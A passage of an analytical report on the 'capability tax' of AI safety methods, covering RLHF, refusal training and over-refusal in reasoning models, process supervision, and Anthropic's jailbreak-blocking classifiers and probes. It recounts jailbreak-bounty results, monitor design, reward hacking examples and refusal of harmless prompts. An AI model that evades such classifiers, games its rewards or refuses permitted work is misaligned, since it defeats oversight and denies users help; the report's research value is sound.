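In Gan's model, restraint by one lab lowers the probability of catastrophe even though its rivals take the lead. When one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing they use for it from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction from a common rule that holds all three labs to the same pace. But if the prize is small compared with what the labs keep anyway, modest restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

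This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the model leaves out two of the objection's main assumptions. In the model, all three labs are equally dangerous when they move at the same speed, and each lab's computing power grows at the same rate whether the lab is ahead or behind. A model in which the leader attracts more investment and takes less care could give the opposite result.

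But the objection treats cautious developers as if they ignored the race. A rushed reasonable developer of the kind Shlegeris describes would weigh the danger of being overtaken when deciding whether to adopt a safety method, and would refuse a method that handed the lead to a reckless rival. That makes the feared outcome less likely, but it also means that even the developer most concerned about safety would not use a method with a large capability tax.

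## Training from human feedback, a safety method that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's alignment team, including Christiano and Leike, then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Other chatbot developers adopted the method voluntarily, which makes it a natural first test of the argument that safety methods with a low capability tax spread.

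GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When a user asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. Given the same request, InstructGPT began the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training that led InstructGPT to respond differently.

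1. *Demonstrations.* About 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, most of which they made up themselves. The model learns to imitate these answers through fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts.
2. *Comparisons.* For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, a contractor ranks between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs in which one answer is better than the other.
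3. *Reward model.* A second model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means a 73% chance that the contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer.
4. *Optimisation.* Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The reward model makes mistakes, and the model could learn to exploit them, so a penalty keeps it close to the version from the first step.

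In the last step, training maximises this quantity:

*reward-model score − β × drift from the first version + γ × fit to pretraining text*

The coefficients β and γ weight the second and third terms. OpenAI added the third term because the model otherwise lost some of its abilities.

### What InstructGPT lost and gained

The table gives the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

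| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback alone | Human feedback plus pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss in these tests, but it helped less when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, and the mixing raised the trained model's score only from 13.1 to 15.2. The mixing also roughly doubled the training time. Strengthening the penalty on drift instead did not restore the lost scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even at 100 times the usual penalty.

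The remedy, mixing in pretraining text, also slightly reduced the safety gain, which the table above does not show. TruthfulQA tests models with questions that invite popular misconceptions. With one standard prompt, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 75% after training on human feedback alone and 69% with pretraining text mixed in.

People liked InstructGPT far more than its test scores would suggest. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt (21% against 41%).

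Test results differed from people's judgments partly because the tests measured performance on tasks that customers seldom asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers did with the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The capability tax mostly affected abilities with little commercial value.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3. Leike's rough estimate of 5 to 20% is higher because it covers all development costs. Even at 20%, the method was very good value. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that human feedback helped their customers more than making the model 100 times larger, and a small model is also much cheaper to run.

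### Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how the capability tax varies with model size, using a gentler method than human feedback. Before each task, they inserted 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the conversations as it would with them. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

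On two sets of programming problems, the conversations made small models much worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues think the long prompt confuses small models. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, both methods slightly reduced performance, by nearly the same amount at every model size. Askell and colleagues caution that stronger methods may reduce performance more.

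OpenAI's scores support this caution. When training used human feedback alone, the largest model lost more than the two smaller ones on all four tests in the table. On SQuADv2, for example, it lost 17.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and 10.0 for the one with 6 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model had more ability to lose. But the scores do show that not every safety method has the low capability tax that prompting has in large models. The tax from human feedback was low only when pretraining text was added to the training, which reduced the losses to similar levels at all three sizes.

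### Why developers adopted it

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes the same sequence of training steps for ChatGPT, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning as the mainstream alignment techniques in industry. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, gave its reasoning model R1 a further round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

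Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT with safety in mind and tried to keep the capability tax low. They warn that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and call their results good news because the tax was low. They also hoped to learn from real use, and saw human feedback as a building block for aligning systems more capable than people.

During training, however, the contractors put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore did what the user asked in most cases, even if it could cause harm. When researchers told it to be respectful, it wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but when they told it to be toxic, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

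Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of similar size. Leike thinks they would have preferred it even if OpenAI had used much more computing power for GPT-3's answers. A company that didn't care about safety would therefore have had good reason to adopt the method, so its usefulness is enough to explain why it spread. Concern for safety helps explain why researchers developed it when they did.

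This makes the case weaker support for the argument about methods with a low capability tax than it first appears. That argument assumes that a developer prefers the safer of two equally good models. InstructGPT was the much better model as well as the safer one, so its success doesn't show what developers do when safety is the only difference. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a closer test, because the customer who makes the request gets less than they asked for.

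### Refusals in reasoning models

Refusals can still be good for business, because few companies would build a customer-service assistant on a model that gives advice about assassinations. But training a model to refuse can damage its other abilities, and some of the largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning that works towards a safe answer. They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

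| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9, more than reasoning training had added. The scores are noisy, especially on AIME24, which has only 30 problems. But on MATH500, which has 500 problems, DirectRefusal cut accuracy from 92% to 49%, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

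Huang and colleagues repeated the science test on two other reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only one point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and made the model no safer.

The safety training itself took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. The method required almost no development effort but severely reduced the model's ability, so a developer that counted only the effort would badly underestimate the safety tax.

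Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment is too simple to show that it is unavoidable. The model saw only harmful questions during safety training, so nothing in the data rewarded it for continuing to reason well. With DirectRefusal, it also practised thinking very briefly, which is poor preparation for competition mathematics. OpenAI had met a milder form of the same problem in InstructGPT and reduced it by mixing other text into the training.

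### Attempts to remove the loss

SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, so the size of the loss was in dispute from the start. Work from 2026 suggests that the loss depends heavily on how developers do the training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, ranks three reasoning models as the safest. The ranking shows that a model can learn to reason at length and still be safer than models that don't, but it doesn't show how much ability the three models lost through safety training.

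Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety data damages a model because another model or a person wrote it. Learning to imitate an unfamiliar style may change much more than a model's willingness to refuse. They asked the model they were about to train to restate the data's reasoning and answers in its own words, and kept the original wherever the restatement was too long or commented on the instructions instead of following them.

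They tested this on a version of s1.1 with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut this to 18.5%, and training on the rewritten data cut it to 48.7%. Average safety was 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data. On two other datasets, rewriting raised accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3% and from 40.7% to 44.1%. Rewriting was a large improvement for little work, but even the best version scored nine points lower on reasoning than the model did before this training.

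Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. The model seems to have already been able to recognize harmful requests, so it needed little training to refuse them. Reasoning got worse as they added more of the original data, so much of the damage in such experiments may come from training far longer than necessary.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, come closest to removing the loss. They train on safety and reasoning together, and correct each step of training that would make reasoning worse. Imagine a map on which going east improves reasoning and going north improves safety. If the safety data calls for a step to the north-west, the method removes the westward part and goes north. If *s* is the direction that improves safety and *r* the direction that improves reasoning, the correction is:

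*corrected s = s − (s·r ÷ r·r) × r, whenever s·r is negative*

Here s·r is negative when the two directions conflict. In their own tests, average scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in a model with 7 billion parameters and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 in one with 14 billion. The smaller model's average safety rose from 44% to 93%. They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and it lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

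The mathematical guarantee behind this method holds approximately, for small steps. It protects only the abilities used in the reasoning data, which do not include willingness to answer harmless questions, so it does not guarantee "no safety tax".

### Refusing harmless requests

Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal on three sets of harmless prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When they added harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training, the rate fell to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. Average safety on two sets of harmful prompts fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

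The reasoning scores seem to belong to the version without the extra harmless prompts, since the safety scores published for the 7-billion-parameter model match that version's. So the model that kept its reasoning almost intact apparently refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. The version with fewer refusals may reason just as well, but the scores don't establish this.

Other training methods produced models that were less safe or refused more harmless prompts. In the same comparison, a model trained on SafeChain refused only 2% of the harmless prompts but was safe on just 59% of the harmful ones. A model trained on the STAR-1 dataset refused 35% and was safe on 94%, and RealSafe-R1 refused 65% and was safe on 97%. Better training can improve the trade-off, since Sun and colleagues' model was safer than STAR-1's and refused less. But none of these methods kept refusals of harmless prompts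 near the original level while making the model reliably safe.

These are research models, and tests of over-refusal favour harmless prompts that look dangerous, so people using a commercial chatbot for ordinary work should see far fewer refusals. But a customer is more likely to notice a refused question than a one-point drop in the model's score on a mathematics test. A developer could therefore adopt safety training with no measurable loss of reasoning and still lose business. Filters outside the model can cause the same problem. The easiest remedy is to make the model less cautious, but this also makes it less safe.

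### Alignment windfalls

The success of human feedback suggests that safety researchers could look for methods that pay for themselves. Supporters of this strategy call such a method an alignment windfall, meaning an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within about three to twelve months. The argument for this strategy has four steps.

1. Companies choose the most profitable of the methods they know about.
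2. They know only some of the possibilities. Young companies in particular plan a few months ahead, and a company that finds a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret.
3. Researchers who discover and publish a windfall can therefore change what companies do without asking them to give anything up.
4. This will matter more if less careful competitors enter the market, because they will reject any method that costs them money.

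Factored cognition, which breaks a large task into small steps that people can check, is another safety method that might improve a product. Scientists who use AI to review the literature need accurate claims they can trace, so a company selling to them has a commercial reason to make its system checkable. Tools that reveal what happens inside a model might also improve products, because they can help engineers find faults. Researchers had similar hopes for process supervision, which rewards each correct step of a model's reasoning. Governments and customers can also make safety commercially valuable. For example, crumple zones became worth advertising once car buyers cared about surviving a crash.

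### The objection that windfalls speed up capabilities

Critics reply that a safety method that improves the product is also a capabilities method. InstructGPT's training, for example, made models more valuable to customers than a hundredfold increase in size did. The added revenue pays for the next, more dangerous generation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

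In Jensen and colleagues' model of competing developers, whether a windfall has a net benefit depends on θ, which measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. As an invented example, suppose a windfall makes a developer 1.5 times as productive at safety and 1.2 times as productive at performance, with no change in spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by 1.5 ÷ 1.2^θ. They improve by 4% if θ is 2 and fall by 13% if θ is 3. A windfall can therefore reduce one kind of risk and increase another that has a higher θ.

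The usual answer to the charge that human feedback sped up capabilities is that someone would have made the commercial improvement anyway. Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions, using public collections of language tasks called FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models, but with so much money at stake, developers would probably have found something like human feedback before long. This reduces the blame for speeding up capabilities, but it also reduces the credit for safety, because any safety that came with the commercial improvement would have arrived anyway too.

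The other half of the objection is that developers will take the profitable part of a method and leave the rest. Suppose one part earns a company $300 million a year and does little for safety, while another costs $50 million a year and protects only outsiders. The company gains $250 million if it has to adopt both parts, but $300 million if it can adopt only the first. The windfall argument is therefore strongest for methods whose parts nobody can separate. A model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and more useful, and no developer would want to undo that. Refusals are easy to separate because the company decides which answers the contractors should prefer, and InstructGPT's training, which put helpfulness first, did separate them.

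Defenders can answer that the profitable part of the training makes it cheaper to protect outsiders. Once a company has contractors, a reward model and working code, it can use them to train refusals as well, as Ouyang and colleagues planned to do next. In the example, this might reduce the cost of protecting outsiders from $50 million to $5 million. The company would still need a reason to spend the $5 million, but a much weaker one would be enough.

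Developers later trained their products to refuse harmful requests. When Sun and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 on harmful prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safe final answers 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 99% of the time. Their developers evidently adopted more of the method than instruction-following. But a chatbot that helps with crimes also brings terrible publicity, so training refusals may have benefited the developers commercially too.

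## Process supervision, which was expected to spread because it raised accuracy

Process supervision trains a reasoning model by grading each step of its work, while the usual alternative, outcome supervision, grades only the final answer. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found that grading steps gave more accurate results, and they considered it safer. They predicted that the accuracy might persuade developers to adopt it. Whether developers did so is an unusually direct test of whether a negative capability tax is enough to make a safety method spread.

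A short problem shows the difference. A box holds 64 pencils, and 16 of them are red. What fraction is red? Suppose a model writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Crossing out the 6 in both numbers leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step is invalid. The same trick wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, so training makes the trick more likely. Process supervision rewards the first step and not the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the drawbacks of each. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards show this, but they are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if the grader makes mistakes.

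### The safety case for rewarding steps

Suppose a company rewards an AI system whenever customer satisfaction scores go up. The system might learn to discard surveys from unhappy customers. A supervisor who judged each step of its plan in advance would reject that step, even if it raised the scores. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, makes this argument about much more capable systems. Ought expects such systems to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easiest way to get a good evaluation. If supervisors instead reward each step for making sense, the system gains nothing by gaming the measured result.

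According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, credits the idea of process-based supervision mainly to Christiano. The argument for it assumes that supervisors can tell a good step from one that only looks good. Grading reasoning for signs of misbehaviour may just teach a model to hide them.

Some early evidence suggested a narrower benefit, which was fewer reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind on primary-school word problems. Both gave similar rates of wrong answers (16.6% with outcome supervision and 14.8% with process supervision in one comparison). But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a reasoning mistake when the model learned only from final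 answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These rates of reasoning mistakes are rough, because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both checkers had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

### OpenAI's comparison and its prediction

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more data. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people labelled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

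The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. It scores a solution by multiplying these probabilities, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of 60%. They also trained an outcome reward model on final answers to predict whether a solution was right. For each of 500 test problems, the GPT-4 model generated 1,860 solutions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Majority voting, the simplest selector, takes the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues also tested the selectors on recent school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question.

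| Selector | Competition problems (500) | Recent exams and competitions (234) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different data. The outcome model had about ten times as much, and the process model's data was mostly wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, with the large process reward model labelling them in place of human graders. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers' explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the attempt as wrong, and more from one that shows where the error is.

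Lightman and colleagues, including Leike, conclude that process supervision has a negative alignment tax and that this "could lead to increased adoption". OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), claims a negative tax "at least in the math domain".

The experiment was narrower than the prediction. It tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions, and the researchers chose not to use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. When *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that the results concerned capability and supported the safety claim only by analogy. That objection seems right, although DeepMind's count of reasoning mistakes provides part of the missing evidence.

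### Why DeepSeek set process rewards aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a developer's attempt to use process rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on mathematics and coding with outcome rewards. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution or ran the model's code on test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

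For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four are correct, training reinforces every step in those four equally, including any wrong ones, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Across many problems, however, that trick mostly leads to wrong answers, so training can discourage it without anyone labelling a step. This takes a huge number of attempts, but a program can grade them without human labour. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, some 70 times the number of solutions behind PRM800K's training labels.

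During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME24 mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH500, whose problems come from the dataset OpenAI had used, it scored 95.9% without a reward model to pick its best answer. But R1-Zero started from a newer model than OpenAI's, so the gap between its 95.9% and OpenAI's 78.2% doesn't measure the effect of the reward.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to check whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling can't keep up with large-scale training. Third, the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes during training, which is called reward hacking. The developer then has to retrain the reward model, which takes more computing and complicates the process.

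DeepSeek's failure with process reward models is compatible with OpenAI's result. DeepSeek agrees that these models are good at ranking finished answers, which is what OpenAI tested, but says that in reinforcement learning their advantages were small compared with the extra computing they required. It adds that its failure does not show that the approach can't work.

OpenAI and DeepSeek also had different alternatives to process supervision. In OpenAI's 2023 test, the selector had no access to the correct answers, so both reward models had to estimate which solutions were right. During training, the developer has the correct answers and can check a model's answers against them exactly. DeepSeek used this check for reasoning tasks and rejected both kinds of learned reward model. The check is much harder to exploit than the outcome reward model that process supervision outperformed in OpenAI's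 test.

None of DeepSeek's three reasons concerns safety. OpenAI's researchers considered a chain of thought that humans endorse to be the main safety benefit of process supervision. But DeepSeek suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover, so it trained R1-Zero without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples.

### What other developers use

OpenAI has not published how it trained its reasoning models o1 and o3, so outsiders can't tell whether it used process supervision, which it had hoped would spread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) infers that OpenAI combines process and outcome rewards, because it published PRM800K and has described using reinforcement learning on o1's reasoning. This evidence is weak. OpenAI may not use a method it published, and reinforcement learning on a chain of thought can reward only the final answer,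 as DeepSeek's did.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning methods for reasoning rely on outcome rewards. Their own method uses process rewards, and several members of the team work at the Chinese company Tencent, so at least one large developer is still studying the idea. The difficulties are much the same as before. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, warns that step-by-step feedback can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes that process rewards are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of an exact answer check.

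### A tax depends on the best alternative

A capability tax is a comparison:

*capability tax = performance of the best alternative − performance with the safety method*

With the 2023 scores, the tax on process supervision was 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 points. In a hypothetical case two years later, process supervision reaches 90% and an improved form of outcome supervision reaches 94% for the same money. The tax would then be four points, even though process supervision had improved by almost 12 points, because outcome supervision had improved more.

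The alternative may also improve for reasons unrelated to the safety method. In DeepSeek's early attempts, outcome rewards did little to improve models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and produced substantial gains only in larger ones. A researcher who compared the methods on the small models could have measured a negative tax that disappeared at larger sizes.

This weakens the hope that a negative tax will produce lasting adoption. A developer that chooses a method only for its accuracy has reason to drop it when a more accurate one appears. Adoption will last only if the method remains the most accurate or the developer values the safety benefit enough to accept the loss of capability. Nothing in DeepSeek's account suggests that the company valued the safety benefit of process supervision. That may be weak evidence about its general attitude to safety, because there was little evidence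 that process supervision prevents serious harm.

Ought had anticipated this. *The spectrum* warns that developers can almost always improve a system on a given measure by training all its parts together on the final result, though the parts may then stop making sense individually. Image recognition and language processing had both moved to this kind of training. Ought also thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were better equipped to train on outcomes than to collect feedback on reasoning, but it hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback would change research habits. OpenAI produced such a result a year later, but outcome-based training improved faster.

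### Where rewards for reasoning survive

Developers have not entirely stopped rewarding reasoning. DeepSeek trained its finished model, R1, with a reward for keeping its chain of thought in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The reward slightly reduces performance, but DeepSeek accepted this small capability tax for the benefit of users, who prefer reasoning they can read.

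Mathematical proofs are a more important exception. A proof often has no final number to check, so the alternative that beat process supervision isn't available. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also from DeepSeek, point out that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. They trained a verifier, a model that looks for faults in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model then learns to write proofs that score well and to assess them honestly:

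*reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment*

If a proof is worthless, the model can receive a reward of up to 0.24 for rating it as worthless and no reward for rating it as perfect. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

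The method avoids or reduces each of the problems that had discouraged DeepSeek from using process rewards. The verifier scores whole proofs, so nobody has to define a step. Experts scored the first proofs, but later ones were labelled automatically. To reduce false reports, another model checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The method takes a lot of computing. For the hardest problems, the search begins with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any proof is revised. DeepSeek accepted this because the method produced an ability that answer checking could not.

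Supporters of process supervision can count this as a partial success, since a developer is again rewarding sound reasoning because it raises capability. The original safety case applies less well, because Ought wanted people, or systems that people understand, to judge whether each step made sense, and models did all the labelling in the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek reports that the models' labels agreed well with expert judgement, but proofs are easy to check this way because experts broadly agree on what makes one valid. They would find it much harder to agree on whether each step of a business plan or a research project was acceptable.

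## Classifiers that block weapons-related requests, and the fall in their cost

A developer can leave its model unchanged and use a second model, called a classifier, to check users' requests and the first model's answers. The classifier sorts text into harmful and harmless, and stops an answer if it recognises instructions for making a weapon. Human feedback won developers over by making answers more accurate, which a classifier doesn't do. Customers also gain almost nothing when a classifier stops somebody else from building a biological weapon, so nearly all of the gain is an external benefit. Classifiers are therefore a much better test than human feedback of whether a low cost is enough for developers to adopt a safety method voluntarily.

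Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic cut the extra computation its classifiers need from about 24% of what the guarded model uses to about 1%. But it had put classifiers on its most capable model before this reduction.

### How the classifiers work

Developers train their models to refuse weapons-related requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions within a field. They reason that making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and that a person without training can't tell when the model gets one wrong. An attacker therefore needs reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions.

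Anthropic builds and runs the classifiers in four steps.

1. Staff write a constitution, a list in plain language of what the model may and may not help with. Explaining school chemistry is on one side and obtaining restricted chemicals is on the other.
2. A language model without refusal training writes example prompts and answers of both kinds. Software then varies them, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
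3. Two other language models learn from these examples and from ordinary harmless questions. One becomes the input classifier, which reads the prompt, and the other becomes the output classifier, which reads the answer.
4. The output classifier works while the guarded model is still writing. After each piece of text it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

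Lowering the classifiers' threshold blocks more answers, both dangerous and harmless. To cover a new danger, Anthropic rewrites the constitution and retrains the classifiers, without changing the guarded model.

### The first version and two opinions of its cost

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype that used classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a great deal of computing, partly because the classifiers were themselves adapted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

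The researchers then built a more practical version of the classifiers from a smaller model. In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the share that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. It increased inference compute by 23.7%, and Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, few enough to be due to chance.

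The two sets of results are for different systems. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which had a higher overhead. The 23.7% figure is for the later version, which had faced only automated attacks. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people got past the classifiers on at least one question about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. The classifiers had made a universal jailbreak laborious to find, which is valuable, but far from impossible.

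Sharma and colleagues concluded that the system remained viable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same overhead and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Both teams worked at Anthropic and shared several members. Neither paper defines a viable overhead, and the second team had by then developed a system with much lower overhead. A researcher's statement that a method's overhead is low enough for deployment is therefore poor evidence of how much overhead a company will accept.

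### How the redesign saved computing

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. This made jailbreaks harder to find but took 50% more computing than the earlier system. They then made two changes to reduce the computing needed.

The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

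| System | Extra computing (earlier system = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 9 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probes | 3.5 | 5 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The cascade saves compute by running a small classifier on all traffic and passing only what looks suspicious, about 10%, to a large one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can be overcautious because its false alarms only trigger a second check, which the user doesn't notice. Newer models and better engineering had already cut the large classifier's compute to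 a third. Together these changes reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

The small classifier now accounted for about 77% of the cost (0.33 out of 0.43), so any further large saving had to come from there. The solution was to use work that the guarded model does anyway. As it writes, the model computes activations, the internal numbers from which it chooses the next piece of text. A linear probe turns these into a score for how harmful the exchange looks:

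*score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + b*

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per piece of text. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe can react to a single odd word, so the researchers trained it on averages over 16 consecutive pieces of text. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the large classifier. The system then combines their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe needs almost no extra compute, so compute use falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, the eightfold reduction the researchers report.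 The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute the exchange classifier needs.

Gooen's proposal to concentrate the safety tax works the same way. The large classifier still costs as much per answer, but it runs on only one answer in 18.

The evidence that the system also became safer is weaker. At the earlier system's failure rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final version would have produced about 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without probes, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. It seems safe to conclude that the final system is not much worse than the first and costs far less.

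How much refusals fell depends on which figure for the earlier system is used as the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. But in the new paper's own comparison, the earlier system flagged only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final version also flagged slightly more traffic than the cascade without probes.

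### Converting the saving to a share of inference

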